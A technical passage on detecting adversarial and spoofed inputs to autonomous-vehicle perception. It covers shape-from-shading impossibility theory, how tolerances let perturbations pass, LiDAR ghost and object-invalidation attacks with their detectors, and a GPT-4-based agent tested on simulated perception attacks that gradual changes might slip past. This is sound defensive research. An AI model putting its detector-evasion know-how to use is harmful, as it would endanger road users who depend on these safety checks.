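A failure is also conditional, because it means only that no scene fits the stated assumptions, one of which may be false. In the worked example, a second lamp at (25, 7) would explain the third shadow, so the picture could be genuine. An analyst can often spot a second lamp because two lamps normally give each object two shadows, but not if something blocks one of the lamps. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) makes the same restriction explicit in its benchmark for trained judges of plausibility,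 where an image counts as inconsistent if its visible evidence conflicts with the stated assumptions, even though some unseen arrangement might explain it.

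## Why real images break idealised physical models

A real photograph can fail a physical consistency check because the check's model of the world is too simple. Every physical check has this problem, but it is easiest to study in shading, where mathematicians have worked out exactly which patterns of light and dark an ideal surface can produce.

### From brightness to slope

*Numerical Shape-From-Shading for Discontinuous Photographic Images* (Kain and Ostrov, 2001) considers a black-and-white photograph of a matte surface, taken from far away with a flash as the only light. In the simplest version, the surface is Lambertian and has a single colour, the light comes from the direction of the camera, and all lines of sight are parallel.

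Let z(x, y) be the depth of the surface at the image point (x, y), and let z_x and z_y be its slopes in the two image directions. A line perpendicular to the surface then has the direction (−z_x, −z_y, 1), and the light lies along (0, 0, 1). The brightness I of a Lambertian surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between these directions. If a point that faces the camera has a brightness of 1, then

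I = 1 / √(1 + z_x² + z_y²)

Writing |∇z|² for z_x² + z_y² and rearranging gives

|∇z|² = 1/I² − 1

This is called an eikonal equation, and |∇z| is the slope in the steepest direction. A brightness of 1 means a slope of 0, 0.8 means a slope of 0.75, and 0.5 means a slope of 1.73, or a tilt of 60°.

The image therefore shows how steep the surface is at each point, but not which way it slopes. The directions must be consistent with each other, because a path around any closed loop on the surface must return to its starting height. For some patterns of brightness, no choice of directions meets this condition.

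### Images that no smooth surface could produce

Horn, Szeliski and Yuille (1993) showed in *Impossible shaded images* that some shading patterns could not be produced by any smooth surface. The typical case is a dark area surrounded by a lighter one, which would require a steep region surrounded by gentle slopes. A real surface can have this shape only if it has a sharp crease or levels off somewhere inside the steep region, which would create a light patch within the dark area.

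Brooks, Chojnacki and Kozera (1992), in *Shading without shape*, give a condition under which no smooth surface exists. Draw a closed curve of length ℓ around a dark spot of radius r, and suppose that no point inside the curve has a brightness of exactly 1. The image is impossible if

4r × (lowest slope in the spot) > ℓ × (highest slope on the curve)

For example, an image might contain a spot of radius 5 and brightness 0.80 at the centre of a circle of radius 10. The brightness rises smoothly from the edge of the spot to 0.98 on the circle. The surface slope is 0.75 in the spot and 0.20 on the circle.

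The steepest uphill path from the centre climbs at least 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 before it leaves the spot. It keeps climbing until it reaches the circle, because a summit would face the camera and have a brightness of 1. The steepest downhill path from the centre reaches the circle at a point at least 3.75 lower than the centre, so the two points on the circle differ in height by at least 7.5. They are at most half a circumference, or 31.4, apart along the circle. At a slope of 0.20, the height can change by only 6.4 over that distance, so no smooth surface can satisfy both requirements.

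Brooks and colleagues illustrate the result with a coin and a rubber sheet in *Recent Existence and Uniqueness Results in Shading Analysis*. If someone glues a coin under a slightly sloping sheet and twists it, part of the sheet becomes steeper and darker. More twisting cannot produce every dark spot on a bright background, because a level point appears somewhere on the sheet before the spot is dark and large enough to break the condition.

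They also describe images that only an infinitely deep surface could produce. A disc whose brightness falls from the centre as √(1 − r²) is the image of a ball of radius 1. A disc whose brightness falls as cos r, reaching black at r = π/2, looks similar, but its surface deepens without limit towards the edge. This difference hardly matters in a digital picture. If the disc had a radius of 1,000 pixels, the depth one pixel from the edge would be only about four times the radius, an ordinary proportion for a real object.

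### Why almost every image may be impossible

These examples are rather special, and a check that rejected only such images would cause little trouble. But Oliensis (1991), in *Uniqueness in Shape from Shading*, argues that impossible images are much more common. He considers images of smooth, matte objects that have a uniform surface, are entirely in view, hide no part of themselves and are lit from the direction of the camera. He proves that the shading determines the shape uniquely for general images of this class, and argues that almost all brightness patterns of this class could not come from any reasonable shape.

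The argument treats the lines of steepest slope as the paths of rolling marbles. If V = ½(1 − 1/I²), the eikonal equation becomes

½|∇z|² + V = 0

This has the same form as the energy equation for a marble of mass 1 in a landscape of potential energy V. The marble's speed corresponds to the slope of the surface, and its path in the image follows the steepest line on the surface. Darker parts of the image have a lower V, so a narrow dark strip acts as a valley. The argument then runs as follows:

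1. On a smooth surface, each sloping point has only one steepest direction, so the paths never cross.
2. Suppose that a point with a brightness of 1 is a peak or a hollow. The brightness around it then determines the shape nearby, apart from whether it is a peak or a hollow, and so determines the paths that meet there.
3. Darken a narrow strip of the image slightly, some distance away, between two neighbouring paths. The marbles roll towards the floor of this valley and cross.
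4. Crossing paths would give the surface two slopes at one point, so the point in step 2 can't be a peak or a hollow after all.
5. Repeat this for every point with a brightness of 1. All of them would now have to be saddles. But an object entirely in view has a point closest to the camera, and that point is not a saddle.

The altered image may still fit some surfaces, but these would have only saddles and would switch between convex and concave along their outline. Oliensis considers such surfaces physically unreasonable and calls the image "effectively impossible". *Solutions Near Singular Points to the Eikonal and Related First Order Non-linear Partial Differential Equations in Two Independent Variables* gives examples of these equations with no smooth saddle-shaped solution, so some brightness patterns do not fit even a smooth saddle.

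The step from "some images" to "almost all images" depends on two claims. The first is that a sufficiently small change to an effectively impossible image leaves it impossible, because the paths still cross. The second is that an arbitrarily small change can make any possible image impossible. If both hold, possible images would be as rare among all images as the points on a line are among all the points on a page.

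Oliensis only conjectures the second claim and says his arguments about impossible images are not proofs. The arguments also concern smooth surfaces, and he notes that a generalised solution, which need not be smooth everywhere, always exists.

### A change of half a grey level

Oliensis tests the argument on the surface

z = x² + 1.5y²

which is closest to the camera at x = y = 0. He darkens a small elliptical region around the point (2.6, 2.6), where the steepest direction is (2, 3), and lines up the long axis of the ellipse with that direction. Starting from points that the change has not affected, he computes several neighbouring paths. They bend towards the middle of the ellipse and cross shortly after leaving it.

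The potential at (2.6, 2.6) is about −44, and the change is at most 1.8. Converting these numbers into brightness shows how slight the change is:

| | Potential V | Brightness I | Grey level (0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −43.9 | 0.1061 | 27.0 |
| Altered | −45.7 | 0.1040 | 26.5 |

The largest difference is about half a grey level in a linear 8-bit image, where each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255 proportional to brightness. Rounding can cause an error that large. The smallest change Oliensis tried was about a twentieth of a grey level, and the paths still crossed.

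The place he chose is dark because the surface there tilts 84° away from the camera. In brighter places, half a grey level changes the potential by less, but the potential itself is also smaller. At a brightness of 0.5, half a level changes it by about 1%, which is between the 4% of the main example and the 0.4% of the smallest change he tried.

Rounding errors don't form neat valleys, so the example does not prove that rounding makes an image impossible. A finite number of pixels also cannot rule out a smooth surface that wiggles between them, so a check has to limit how quickly the slope may change. With such a limit, an exact check would probably reject most genuine photographs. Oliensis expects that digitised, noisy images will often match no acceptable surface exactly. *Instability of the eikonal equation and shape from shading* (2000) proves that the problem is unstable even where theorems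 guarantee that a smooth solution exists and is unique.

### Allowing creases

A check that allows creases and tests only whether some surface fits the image would never reject anything, because such a generalised solution always exists.

A one-dimensional example shows how easily a surface with creases can fit an image. Suppose the brightness implies that the surface has a slope of size 2|x| between x = −1 and x = 1, and that its height is 0 at both ends. The smooth dome with height 1 − x² fits. *Analysis and approximation of some Shape-from-Shading models for non-Lambertian surfaces* (2015) notes that reflecting part of such a dome in a horizontal line gives another solution. For example, reflecting everything above a height of 0.5 turns the top into a hollow with height x². The slope changes direction at the two creases but keeps the same size, so the brightness matches that of the smooth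 dome everywhere.

Researchers usually use a rule to choose one of these solutions. Kain and Ostrov use the viscosity solution. For a continuous image, this solution is unique once the heights are known along the edge of the picture and at every point with a brightness of 1. Any creases in it point towards the camera. They warn that this surface may not be the real one. One sign of this is that the computed height differs from the known height at a point with a brightness of 1.

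A compromise would be to accept creases only where the image shows an edge. Kain and Ostrov point out that a real crease almost always causes a jump in brightness, since its two sides are rarely equally steep, so a crease with no visible edge would be suspicious. But if small errors have left a genuine photograph without a smooth solution, the best-fitting surface may contain such creases too. The check would therefore still need a tolerance for how large a crease to ignore.

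### Where the misfit comes from

Errors in solving the shading equation are not the main obstacle. *Height and Gradient from Shading* (Horn, 1989) tested a program on a computer-generated picture of a steep ravine in New Hampshire, which had no noise and followed the shading model perfectly. Given suitable information about the edges, the program recovered the 231 by 178 grid of heights exactly. Horn expected that other errors could dominate in real images.

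The table shows how some of these errors affect the eikonal equation. The sizes come from calculations for simple cases, not from measurements of photographs, and will vary with the camera and scene.

| Source of misfit | Effect in a simple case |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | A surface tilted by up to 3.6° gets the same value as one that faces the camera |
| Random noise | A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 1%, or 2.5 grey levels at full brightness |
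| Darkening away from the centre of the picture | A point 5° off-centre loses 1.5% of its brightness, and one 20° off-centre loses 22% |
| A nearby flash | If the flash is 1 metre away, a point 10 centimetres further back receives 17% less light |
| Varying surface colour | A patch that faces the camera but is 5% darker than the rest appears to tilt by 18° |
| Gloss | If a highlight is twice as bright as the matte surface and sets the scale, a matte patch that faces the camera appears to tilt by 60° |
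| Light bounced between surfaces | An extra 0.05 of brightness on a patch at 0.30 makes it appear 3° less steep |
| Lens distortion | A distortion of 1% moves a point 1,000 pixels from the centre by 10 pixels |
| Camera processing | A typical tone curve stores a brightness of 0.50 as about 0.73, so a 60° tilt looks like 43° |

According to the formula in Horn's report, brightness falls with the fourth power of the cosine of the angle from the camera's axis, so the image darkens away from the centre. This darkening can far exceed the half grey level of Oliensis's example, but it is predictable, so engineers who know the lens can divide it out. They can often correct lens distortion and the camera's tone curve in the same way. Noise, gloss and bounced light are harder to remove because they change with the scene.

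Lighting is rarely as simple as idealised models assume. *A Lighting-Invariant Point Processor for Shading* attributes the fragility of shading methods partly to light that varies across a surface, for example because one part shades another.

Some materials are not even approximately Lambertian. Horn describes the dark plains of the Moon, whose brightness depends on the ratio of the cosine of the angle at which light arrives to the cosine of the angle at which it leaves towards the viewer. At full Moon, the Sun is almost directly behind the viewer, so the two angles are nearly equal and the ratio is about 1 everywhere. Lit this way, a ball of this material would look equally bright from centre to edge, whereas a Lambertian ball would fall to 60% of its central brightness at four-fifths of its radius. The eikonal equation would fit the evenly bright disc perfectly, but would interpret it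 as a flat plate facing the camera instead of a ball.

### What a tolerance gives away

Let the residual r(x) be the smallest distance between an image x and any image that the model can produce. If the tolerance τ on this residual exceeds the misfit from all the sources above, every genuine photograph passes.

An attacker who changes the image by δ can increase the residual by no more than the size of the change:

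r(x + δ) ≤ r(x) + ‖δ‖

By the triangle inequality, the surface that best fits the original image also fits the altered one, with an error at most ‖δ‖ larger. Any change no larger than τ − r(x) therefore passes the check, even if the attacker knows nothing about the check.

Suppose a detector measures the distance between an image and the physical model's prediction as the largest error at any pixel. If a genuine photograph differs from the prediction by 4 grey levels and the tolerance is 12, every adversarial perturbation within the common budget of 8 levels passes. Lowering the tolerance to 5 would guarantee acceptance only for perturbations of up to one level, but it would also trigger false alarms on genuine photographs with slightly more gloss or noise.

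An informed attacker can also change the brightness in a way that matches a change in the shape of the surface. This does not raise the residual, so the change would go undetected even with a tolerance of zero.

The proof that the dark spot from earlier is impossible weakens quickly once we allow a tolerance, because the slope on the circle may then be a little higher than the brightness implies, and the slope in the spot a little lower. The table gives the brightness below which the same condition still proves the spot impossible.

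| Tolerance | In grey levels | Spot must be darker than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 0.72 |

The original spot, with a brightness of 0.80, passes at a tolerance of 0.01. At tolerances above 0.02, the surface could face the camera directly somewhere near the circle, so the condition no longer applies as it stands. A shading check with a tolerance of a few grey levels can still catch a forger who adds a very dark spot while ignoring the shape beneath it, but it is poorly suited to finding faint adversarial perturbations.

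### Other ways to allow for misfit

Interval constraints give each measurement its own permitted range. Shimshoni and Ponce, in *Recovering the Shape of Polyhedra Using Line-Drawing Analysis and Complex Reflectance Models*, use them for line drawings of flat-faced solids, where exact rules are similarly fragile. In a drawing of a triangular pyramid with its top cut off, the three side edges must meet at one point when extended, and moving one corner slightly makes the drawing impossible. Shimshoni and Ponce keep all the rules but let each corner lie anywhere within a stated error bound, then use a linear programme to test whether any solid fits. The wedges in the shadow test serve the same purpose.

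If the model is otherwise correct, intervals cause a false alarm only when some error exceeds its bound. But an attacker can use the full range everywhere at once, which random errors almost never do. Rounding errors spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 have an average square of 0.083, while shifting every pixel by 0.5 raises it to 0.25. Limiting the combined error as well as each individual error would detect this.

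A robust residual instead limits how much any one pixel can contribute. Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, of which 100 lie in a highlight and miss the model by 100 grey levels, while the others miss by 1. The average squared error is 101, nearly all of it from the highlight. Capping each pixel's squared error at 9 lowers the average to 1.08, and the photograph passes. The cap also helps an attacker who covers a square of 10 by 10 pixels with a sticker, because those 100 pixels can add no more to the average than the highlight did. Robust residuals therefore suit systems that have a separate defence against patches, such as the masks described earlier.

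Researchers have also tried to reduce the misfit itself by using richer models. They have replaced the Lambertian rule with the Oren–Nayar model, which describes rough matte surfaces such as plaster, and with the Phong and Blinn–Phong models, which add highlights. For a factory that inspects a single material, Horn suggests measuring how a sample reflects light at different angles, or photographing a sphere of the material, since a sphere's slope is known at every point. Either method can greatly reduce misfit without making the model more flexible.

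Modelling more of the physics can even rule out some interpretations of an image. *A unified approach to the well-posedness of some non-Lambertian models* (2016) adds the weakening of light with distance to all three models and finds that each then has at most one viscosity solution. Without this weakening, the same image could fit both a bulge and a hollow.

Adding unknowns to a physical model lets it explain more images. In the extreme case, a model that allows any surface colour at every point rules out no image, because it can explain each one as a flat sheet with that image printed on it. This is why Horn says that recovering shape from a single image requires assuming a uniform surface. A model needs enough unknowns to fit real materials, but each one also gives a forger another way to make a false image fit the model.

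Engineers can also fit the tolerance to real images by measuring the residuals of genuine photographs and accepting, say, 99% of them. They don't need to list every source of misfit, because the photographs already contain them. However, the least ideal scenes determine the tolerance for the rest. If 95 of 100 photographs show matte scenes with a residual of 2 grey levels and five show glossy scenes with a residual of 20, accepting 99% requires a tolerance of 20. An attacker can then change any of the matte photographs by 18 levels. Separate tolerances for matte and glossy scenes would leave less room for this, provided that an attacker can't make a matte scene count as glossy.

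For a fixed camera and a known material, measuring the reflection and then fitting a tight tolerance seems the best of these options. On an open road, where materials and lighting vary, any tolerance that accepts most genuine images will probably be too wide to detect small perturbations.

### A perfect fit to the wrong scene

A residual of zero still doesn't guarantee that the system has found the right surface. The brightness pattern I = 1/√(1 + x² + y²) fits a bowl with depth (x² + y²)/2, the same bowl turned inside out, and a saddle with depth xy, because all three are equally steep at every point (x, y). Oliensis's uniqueness theorem doesn't apply because it requires an object with its whole outline in view.

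Physical objects can have the same effect. The University of Toronto's *Shape from Shading* page shows 3D-printed objects that researchers designed to be ambiguous. When lit from a particular direction, each appears to have a shape very different from its real one.

When the surface colour and the light are both unknown, the ambiguity affects every matte object. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, named the effect after the shallow sculptures that appear to have full depth from the front. They consider a surface f(x, y) that a distant camera views and replace it with

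λf(x, y) + μx + νy

where λ stretches or flattens the surface, and μ and ν tilt it. If the surface colour and the light change to match, the new surface produces exactly the same image, including the shadows.

A two-dimensional example shows how the changes cancel out. The first coordinate points right and the second towards the camera. A white surface receives light L = (0.6, 0.8), and its brightness is its reflectance times N · L, where N is the direction it faces. We then flatten the surface to half its depth (λ = 0.5, μ = ν = 0) and change the light to (1.2, 0.8), which is 44% stronger and comes from further to the side.

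| Original direction | Original reflectance | Flattened direction | Flattened reflectance | Brightness of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.80 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.35, 0.94) | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (−0.35, 0.94) | 0.85 | 0.28 |

If the sloping parts of the flattened surface are painted slightly darker, no measurement of brightness can distinguish it from the original. More pictures from the same viewpoint don't help, however many lights there are, because every lighting of one surface has a matching lighting of the other. Belhumeur and colleagues conclude that no recognition algorithm can use such images to tell the objects apart.

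Small movements may not reveal an object's true shape. In one example with three versions of a human head, turning the normal head by 5° gave almost the same picture as turning a flattened one by 7° or an elongated one by 3.5°. Someone who did not know the angle could not tell from these pictures which head was which. If the surface colour and the strength of the light are known, the only remaining ambiguity is between the shape and its mirror image in depth, and cast shadows can show which is correct.

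The ambiguity limits what a car can infer from shading. If the light comes from beside the camera, as headlights roughly do, the flattened object produces the same image under the same lighting. As λ approaches zero, the paint accounts for more of the shading, until the object is a flat picture. A shading check that allows for unknown surface colours would therefore accept a well-made picture of a cyclist on the back of a van as a real cyclist.

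## Checking sensors against each other and over time

A car usually has more evidence than the shading in a single image. It may carry several cameras, a LiDAR and motion sensors that all record the same scene many times a second, so a detector can test whether different recordings could have come from the same scene.

The extra sensors also give an attacker more to interfere with. In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker fires laser pulses that the sensor registers as reflections, which adds false points to its point cloud. Enough of these can make the car's software report a "ghost", an object that isn't there, and brake for it.

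### The empty space behind an object

Laser pulses can't pass through a solid object, so a LiDAR records no points in the region behind it. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) call this region a 3D shadow and use it to check whether a detected object is real. If the object is fake, most pulses pass through its apparent location and return from the road behind it.

Shadow-Catcher starts from the box that the car's software draws around an object. Seen from above, the lines from the sensor through the outermost corners of the box mark the sides of the shadow. Its length is

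l = d × h / (H − h)

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h the object's height and H the sensor's height. The pulse that just clears the top of the object has dropped by H − h over the distance d, and it has to drop by another h to reach the road.

With a sensor 1.8 metres up, a child 1.2 metres tall at a distance of 6 metres casts a shadow 6 × 1.2 / 0.6 = 12 metres long. If the box is 10 centimetres too tall, the predicted length rises to 15.6 metres. An object as tall as the sensor casts a shadow that extends to the limit of the sensor's range.

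### Scoring stray points

Real shadows are rarely empty, because the box is usually larger than the object and a taller vehicle or a tree branch further back can put points inside the predicted region. Hau and colleagues got the best results by examining only the lowest 20 centimetres above the road, where few such points appear.

They also give each stray point a weight that depends on its position. Let a be its position along the shadow, from 0 at the object to 1 at the far end, and let b be its position across the shadow, from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side. Then

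weight = 0.5^(a/α) × 0.5^(b/α)

score = (average weight − m) / (1 − m), where m = 0.5^(2/α)

The constant α sets how quickly the weight falls. The score is 1 if every point lies on the centre line right behind the object, and 0 if every point lies in a far corner. The detector flags the object if the score exceeds 0.2.

For example, with α = 0.5, a single point at a = 0.1 and b = 0.1 gives a score of 0.74, so the detector flags the object. A single point at a = 0.9 and b = 0.8 gives 0.03, and the object passes.

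### How well the shadow check works

Hau and colleagues looked for shadows in 120 scenes from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings from Karlsruhe. They found shadows for 597 of 607 labelled objects, but only 41 of 45 pedestrians. A shadow can be impossible to identify when another object stands directly behind the one casting it, such as a van behind a person.

Shadow-Catcher was then tested on recorded scenes with ghost cars, pedestrians and cyclists added 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car. It had a detection rate of 94%, a false alarm rate of 6.9% and an overall accuracy of 94%. Most of the ghosts it missed stood where the LiDAR had recorded no road surface, so there were no points to show that they were fake.

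The KITTI scenes contained about five labelled objects each. At ten scans a second, a false alarm rate of 6.9% on real objects would produce three or four false flags a second, although many would be for the same object in successive scans.

### The 200-point attacker

The shadow check works only if the attacker can't add many points. The LiDAR normally keeps just the strongest return from each pulse, so every false point replaces the real one behind it. A fake object with enough points would therefore have a convincing shadow.

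Hau and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add at most 200 points. A patch of clear road 2 metres square returns an average of 859 points between 5 and 10 metres from their sensor, far more than this attacker could replace, but only 196 between 15 and 20 metres. They therefore put the detector's effective range at 10 metres, which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds.

The limit of 200 points comes from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), which measured it on one LiDAR model and attributed it to the attack hardware. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes a later set-up that can add thousands. Hau and colleagues acknowledge that no defence would be viable against an attacker who could match the density of the LiDAR's own points.

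Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses and give them recognisable patterns. According to the survey, this makes it harder to add a fake object of a chosen shape, but researchers have found another attack that removes real objects from these sensors' point clouds. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes jamming that turns the point cloud into nearly random noise, and reports that earlier countermeasures do not stop a car from missing pedestrians. A detector might notice that such a point cloud is corrupted, but it can't recover the pedestrian from it.

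Ghosts at medium range may be a greater concern than nearby ones. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Qingzhao Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 121 papers and concluded that creating a ghost within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR remains difficult, while a moving ghost at medium range is more feasible. If the ghost persists over many scans, the car may predict that it will cross the car's path, and brake hard. Such a ghost could easily be outside Shadow-Catcher's 10-metre range.

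### Making a real object look fake

Attackers can also exploit the ghost detector itself. If they can add points to the shadow of a real pedestrian, the detector may flag the pedestrian as a ghost. Hau and colleagues call this an object invalidation attack. A car that ignores every flagged object would then fail to brake for the pedestrian, which is worse than braking for a ghost.

The defence is a second classifier that examines how the points in a suspicious shadow cluster. The LiDAR still records much of the road behind a ghost, so the points there form many clusters. Only 4% of ghost shadows had no clusters, compared with 86% of real shadows. The classifier distinguished the two with about 96% accuracy.

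Hau and colleagues calculated that an attacker with full knowledge of this classifier would need to add at least 200 points to make a real shadow without clusters look like a ghost's. The other 14% of real shadows already contain clusters, so fewer points may be enough to disguise them. The 200-point minimum also offers little protection against equipment that can add thousands.

This was the only part of the evaluation in which the attacker adapted to the detector. The ghosts in the main test were copies of real objects, reduced to 200 points and not optimised to lower the shadow score.

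### Objects with no past

A fake object can appear suddenly in a LiDAR scan, whereas a real one was normally somewhere nearby in the scans just before. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes a detector, 3D-TC2, that uses this difference. A neural network uses the previous 20 scans to predict what should occupy each cell of an overhead map. If the vehicle's software reports a car where the network predicted mostly background cells, 3D-TC2 flags it.

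This check depends on how well the network recognises each kind of object. 3D-TC2 caught over 98% of ghost cars but only about half of ghost pedestrians. It also caught 95% of ghost cyclists with one of the two object detectors tested, but this probably means little, because on ordinary scans the network recognised a cyclist in only about 1% of the cells inside the boxes around nearby cyclists. 3D-TC2 might well have flagged real cyclists too.

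Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, avoid this problem by tracking points instead of recognised objects. Their detector follows four steps:

1. It estimates how each point is moving, with a penalty if neighbouring points move differently. Without the penalty, false points can distort the estimate.
2. It moves the points from ten earlier scans to where they should be now.
3. It overlays the new scan and groups nearby points into clusters.
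4. It discards every cluster that contains a point from an earlier scan. If too much remains, it flags the scan.

The table shows their comparison on ghosts of up to 200 points. CARLO is an older detector that uses the number of points inside and behind an object's box. PointPillars and SECOND are the two object detectors tested with 3D-TC2.

| Detector | False alarms | Ghost cars caught | Ghost cyclists caught | Ghost pedestrians caught |
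|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

CARLO did no better than chance here, although its original evaluation reported that only 5.5% of ghost-car attacks still succeeded. A physical check that works on one set of recordings can evidently fail on another.

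ADoPT's figures are somewhat optimistic because Cho and colleagues tuned its clustering settings for the best results on these attacks. For ghosts of at most 64 points, they used different settings and got a detection rate of 85.4% with 9.3% false alarms. A car in traffic would have to use the same settings for every attack because it wouldn't know which to expect.

The detector also takes 2.1 seconds to check a scan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds but keeps only about 87% of the detection accuracy.

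### Ghosts that persist

You et al. and Cho et al. tested only ghosts that appeared in a single scan. A ghost that lasts longer also appears in earlier scans, and Qingzhao Zhang et al. consider such attacks achievable with existing techniques.

Cho and colleagues suggest deleting the false points as soon as the detector flags them, so that no history of the ghost builds up across scans. This works only if the detector flags the ghost in every scan. If it catches a ghost pedestrian in 95.2% of scans and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in ten scans is 39%.

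Deleting flagged points also endangers real people. Like a ghost, a child who steps out from behind a parked van doesn't appear in earlier scans. If the system deletes the child's points from the first scan, the child will still have no history in the second, and the detector could flag the child repeatedly. If the system keeps the points, the child soon builds up a history, but so does a ghost that persists across scans.

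### Movement that fits the label

A motion check can also test whether an object's movement fits its label. PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed to detect attacks that make a camera system mislabel an object. As *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) explains, a recurrent neural network, which is suited to sequences, predicts an object's class from how its box moves and changes size in the video. The detector then compares this prediction with the label from the image and raises an alarm if, for example, an object labeled "pedestrian" moves like a car.

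PercepGuard's developers reported a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Tests by other researchers found weaker results:

- *Fight Fire with Fire* tested it on 147 sequences in which an attack had turned cars into "pedestrians". Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.781 out of 1.
- *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested an attack that shifts the boxes slightly without changing their labels. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes.
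- *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on cameras that follow a moving target. One version of this attack reduced PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%, which is lower than its false alarm rate on ordinary scenes.

The second test is somewhat unfair because PercepGuard checks for wrong labels, and these labels were right. But it does show that the check is narrow. PercepGuard can miss a box that is half a metre out of place, because the box still moves the way a car does.

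A fixed pattern on an object can also cause errors that change smoothly over time. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a pattern that misleads a car's camera system differently from each viewing angle. As the car approaches, the object's estimated position drifts in a way that looks like real motion, and the car brakes unnecessarily. The paper lists motion checks as a possible defence that would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

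### Asking a language model whether a scene makes sense

Some inconsistencies are easier to describe in words than in equations. A stop sign should not move, for example, and a pedestrian should not travel at 70 km/h. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, give this kind of rule to a language model. Their system, HUDSON, writes a description of the scene from the labels, positions and speeds that the car's software reports over several frames. The language model then checks whether the scene is consistent and chooses an action, such as slowing down or changing lanes.

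They tested HUDSON on 3,300 simulated attacks. With GPT-4, it detected 83% and made a safe decision in 86%, but the results varied a lot from one kind of attack to another:

| Change to the scene | Detected | Safe decision |
|---|---|---|
| A sign or vehicle gets the wrong label | 100% | 100% |
| An object disappears | 100% | 100% |
| A false stop sign appears | 90% | 13% |
| A false pedestrian appears | 72% | 77% |
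| A pedestrian seems to move into the car's path | 25% | 73% |
| The vehicle ahead seems to move out of the lane | 48% | 45% |

HUDSON usually detected the false stop sign but stopped for it anyway. It was much worse at detecting false movements, which requires comparing positions and speeds, than at detecting that an object had vanished.

It also flagged 7 of 100 ordinary scenes. In five of them, the road around the car was empty, which GPT-4 considered unrealistic. The other two contained a real inconsistency, caused by a simulator bug and not an attack.

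GPT-4 took 11.8 seconds on average to answer. A car at 50 km/h travels 164 metres in that time, so the system could not have reacted to most dangers. Newer models may be faster and more accurate. The attacks in these tests did not adapt to HUDSON, and each began abruptly after four correct frames. An attacker who changed the scene gradually might avoid the sudden jumps that GPT-4 was told to look for.

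### Overlapping cameras

Two cameras that see the same object from different positions provide a direct test of its distance. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length f, measured in pixels, a point at distance Z shifts between their images by

shift = f × B / Z

With f = 1,000 and B = 0.5 metres, a point 20 metres away shifts by 25 pixels between the two images, and one 30 metres away by about 17. Suppose a projector casts a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, with the feet 20 metres away and the chest 30 metres away. A standing person's chest would shift by about 25 pixels, like the feet, but the projected chest shifts by only about 17, so the figure can't be a standing person.

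*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that learns what should be consistent, rather than calculating it. The detector receives images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. One part of the network compares images across cameras, and another compares them across the two moments. The detector then labels the input as normal or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or small pixel changes that create ghost objects.

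In a driving simulator, AD² labelled all 4,450 test inputs correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. Another network, CyberDet, reached 98.1% on the same test. However, AD² was trained on the same three attacks used in the test, so it could have learned to recognise their visible traces without comparing the cameras.

Detectors that had not been trained on the attacks did much worse. Two of them, trained only on normal pictures, caught every blurred input but none with ghost objects. This suggests that AD² might also struggle with an attack it hadn't been trained on. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers knew nothing about the detector, but argue that adapting to it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals.

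### When sensors disagree

Cameras and LiDARs measure different things, so an attack on one often leaves the other unaffected. The table shows what each might report in five situations.

| Situation | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| A person in daylight | Person | Person |
| A pedestrian projected onto the road | Person | Nothing |
| A LiDAR ghost | Nothing | Person |
| A person in dark clothes at night | Possibly nothing | Person |
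| A real object shaped to escape both | Nothing | Nothing |

Disagreement shows that at least one sensor, or the software that interprets it, is wrong, but not which one. The LiDAR ghost and the person in dark clothes can produce the same pair of reports. A system that always relied on the camera would ignore the ghost but might hit the person, while one that braked whenever either sensor reported an obstacle would brake for every ghost. Further evidence, such as the shadow behind the object, could help distinguish the two cases.

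The same principle can protect a car's estimate of its own position. Many vehicles locate themselves by matching LiDAR scans to one another or to a map, and false points can shift the result. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) compare the LiDAR position with one calculated from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and don't respond to laser light. They report that the comparison accurately detects spoofing, including their own new attack, and greatly reduces position error.

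Inertial sensors also have errors, however, and the resulting position error grows with time. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the calculated position is off by half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. A check over a long period therefore needs a wide tolerance, which an attacker can exploit by shifting the position slowly. Frequent comparisons over short periods allow a tighter tolerance, but a slow shift may stay within that tolerance each time.

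### A real object that both sensors miss

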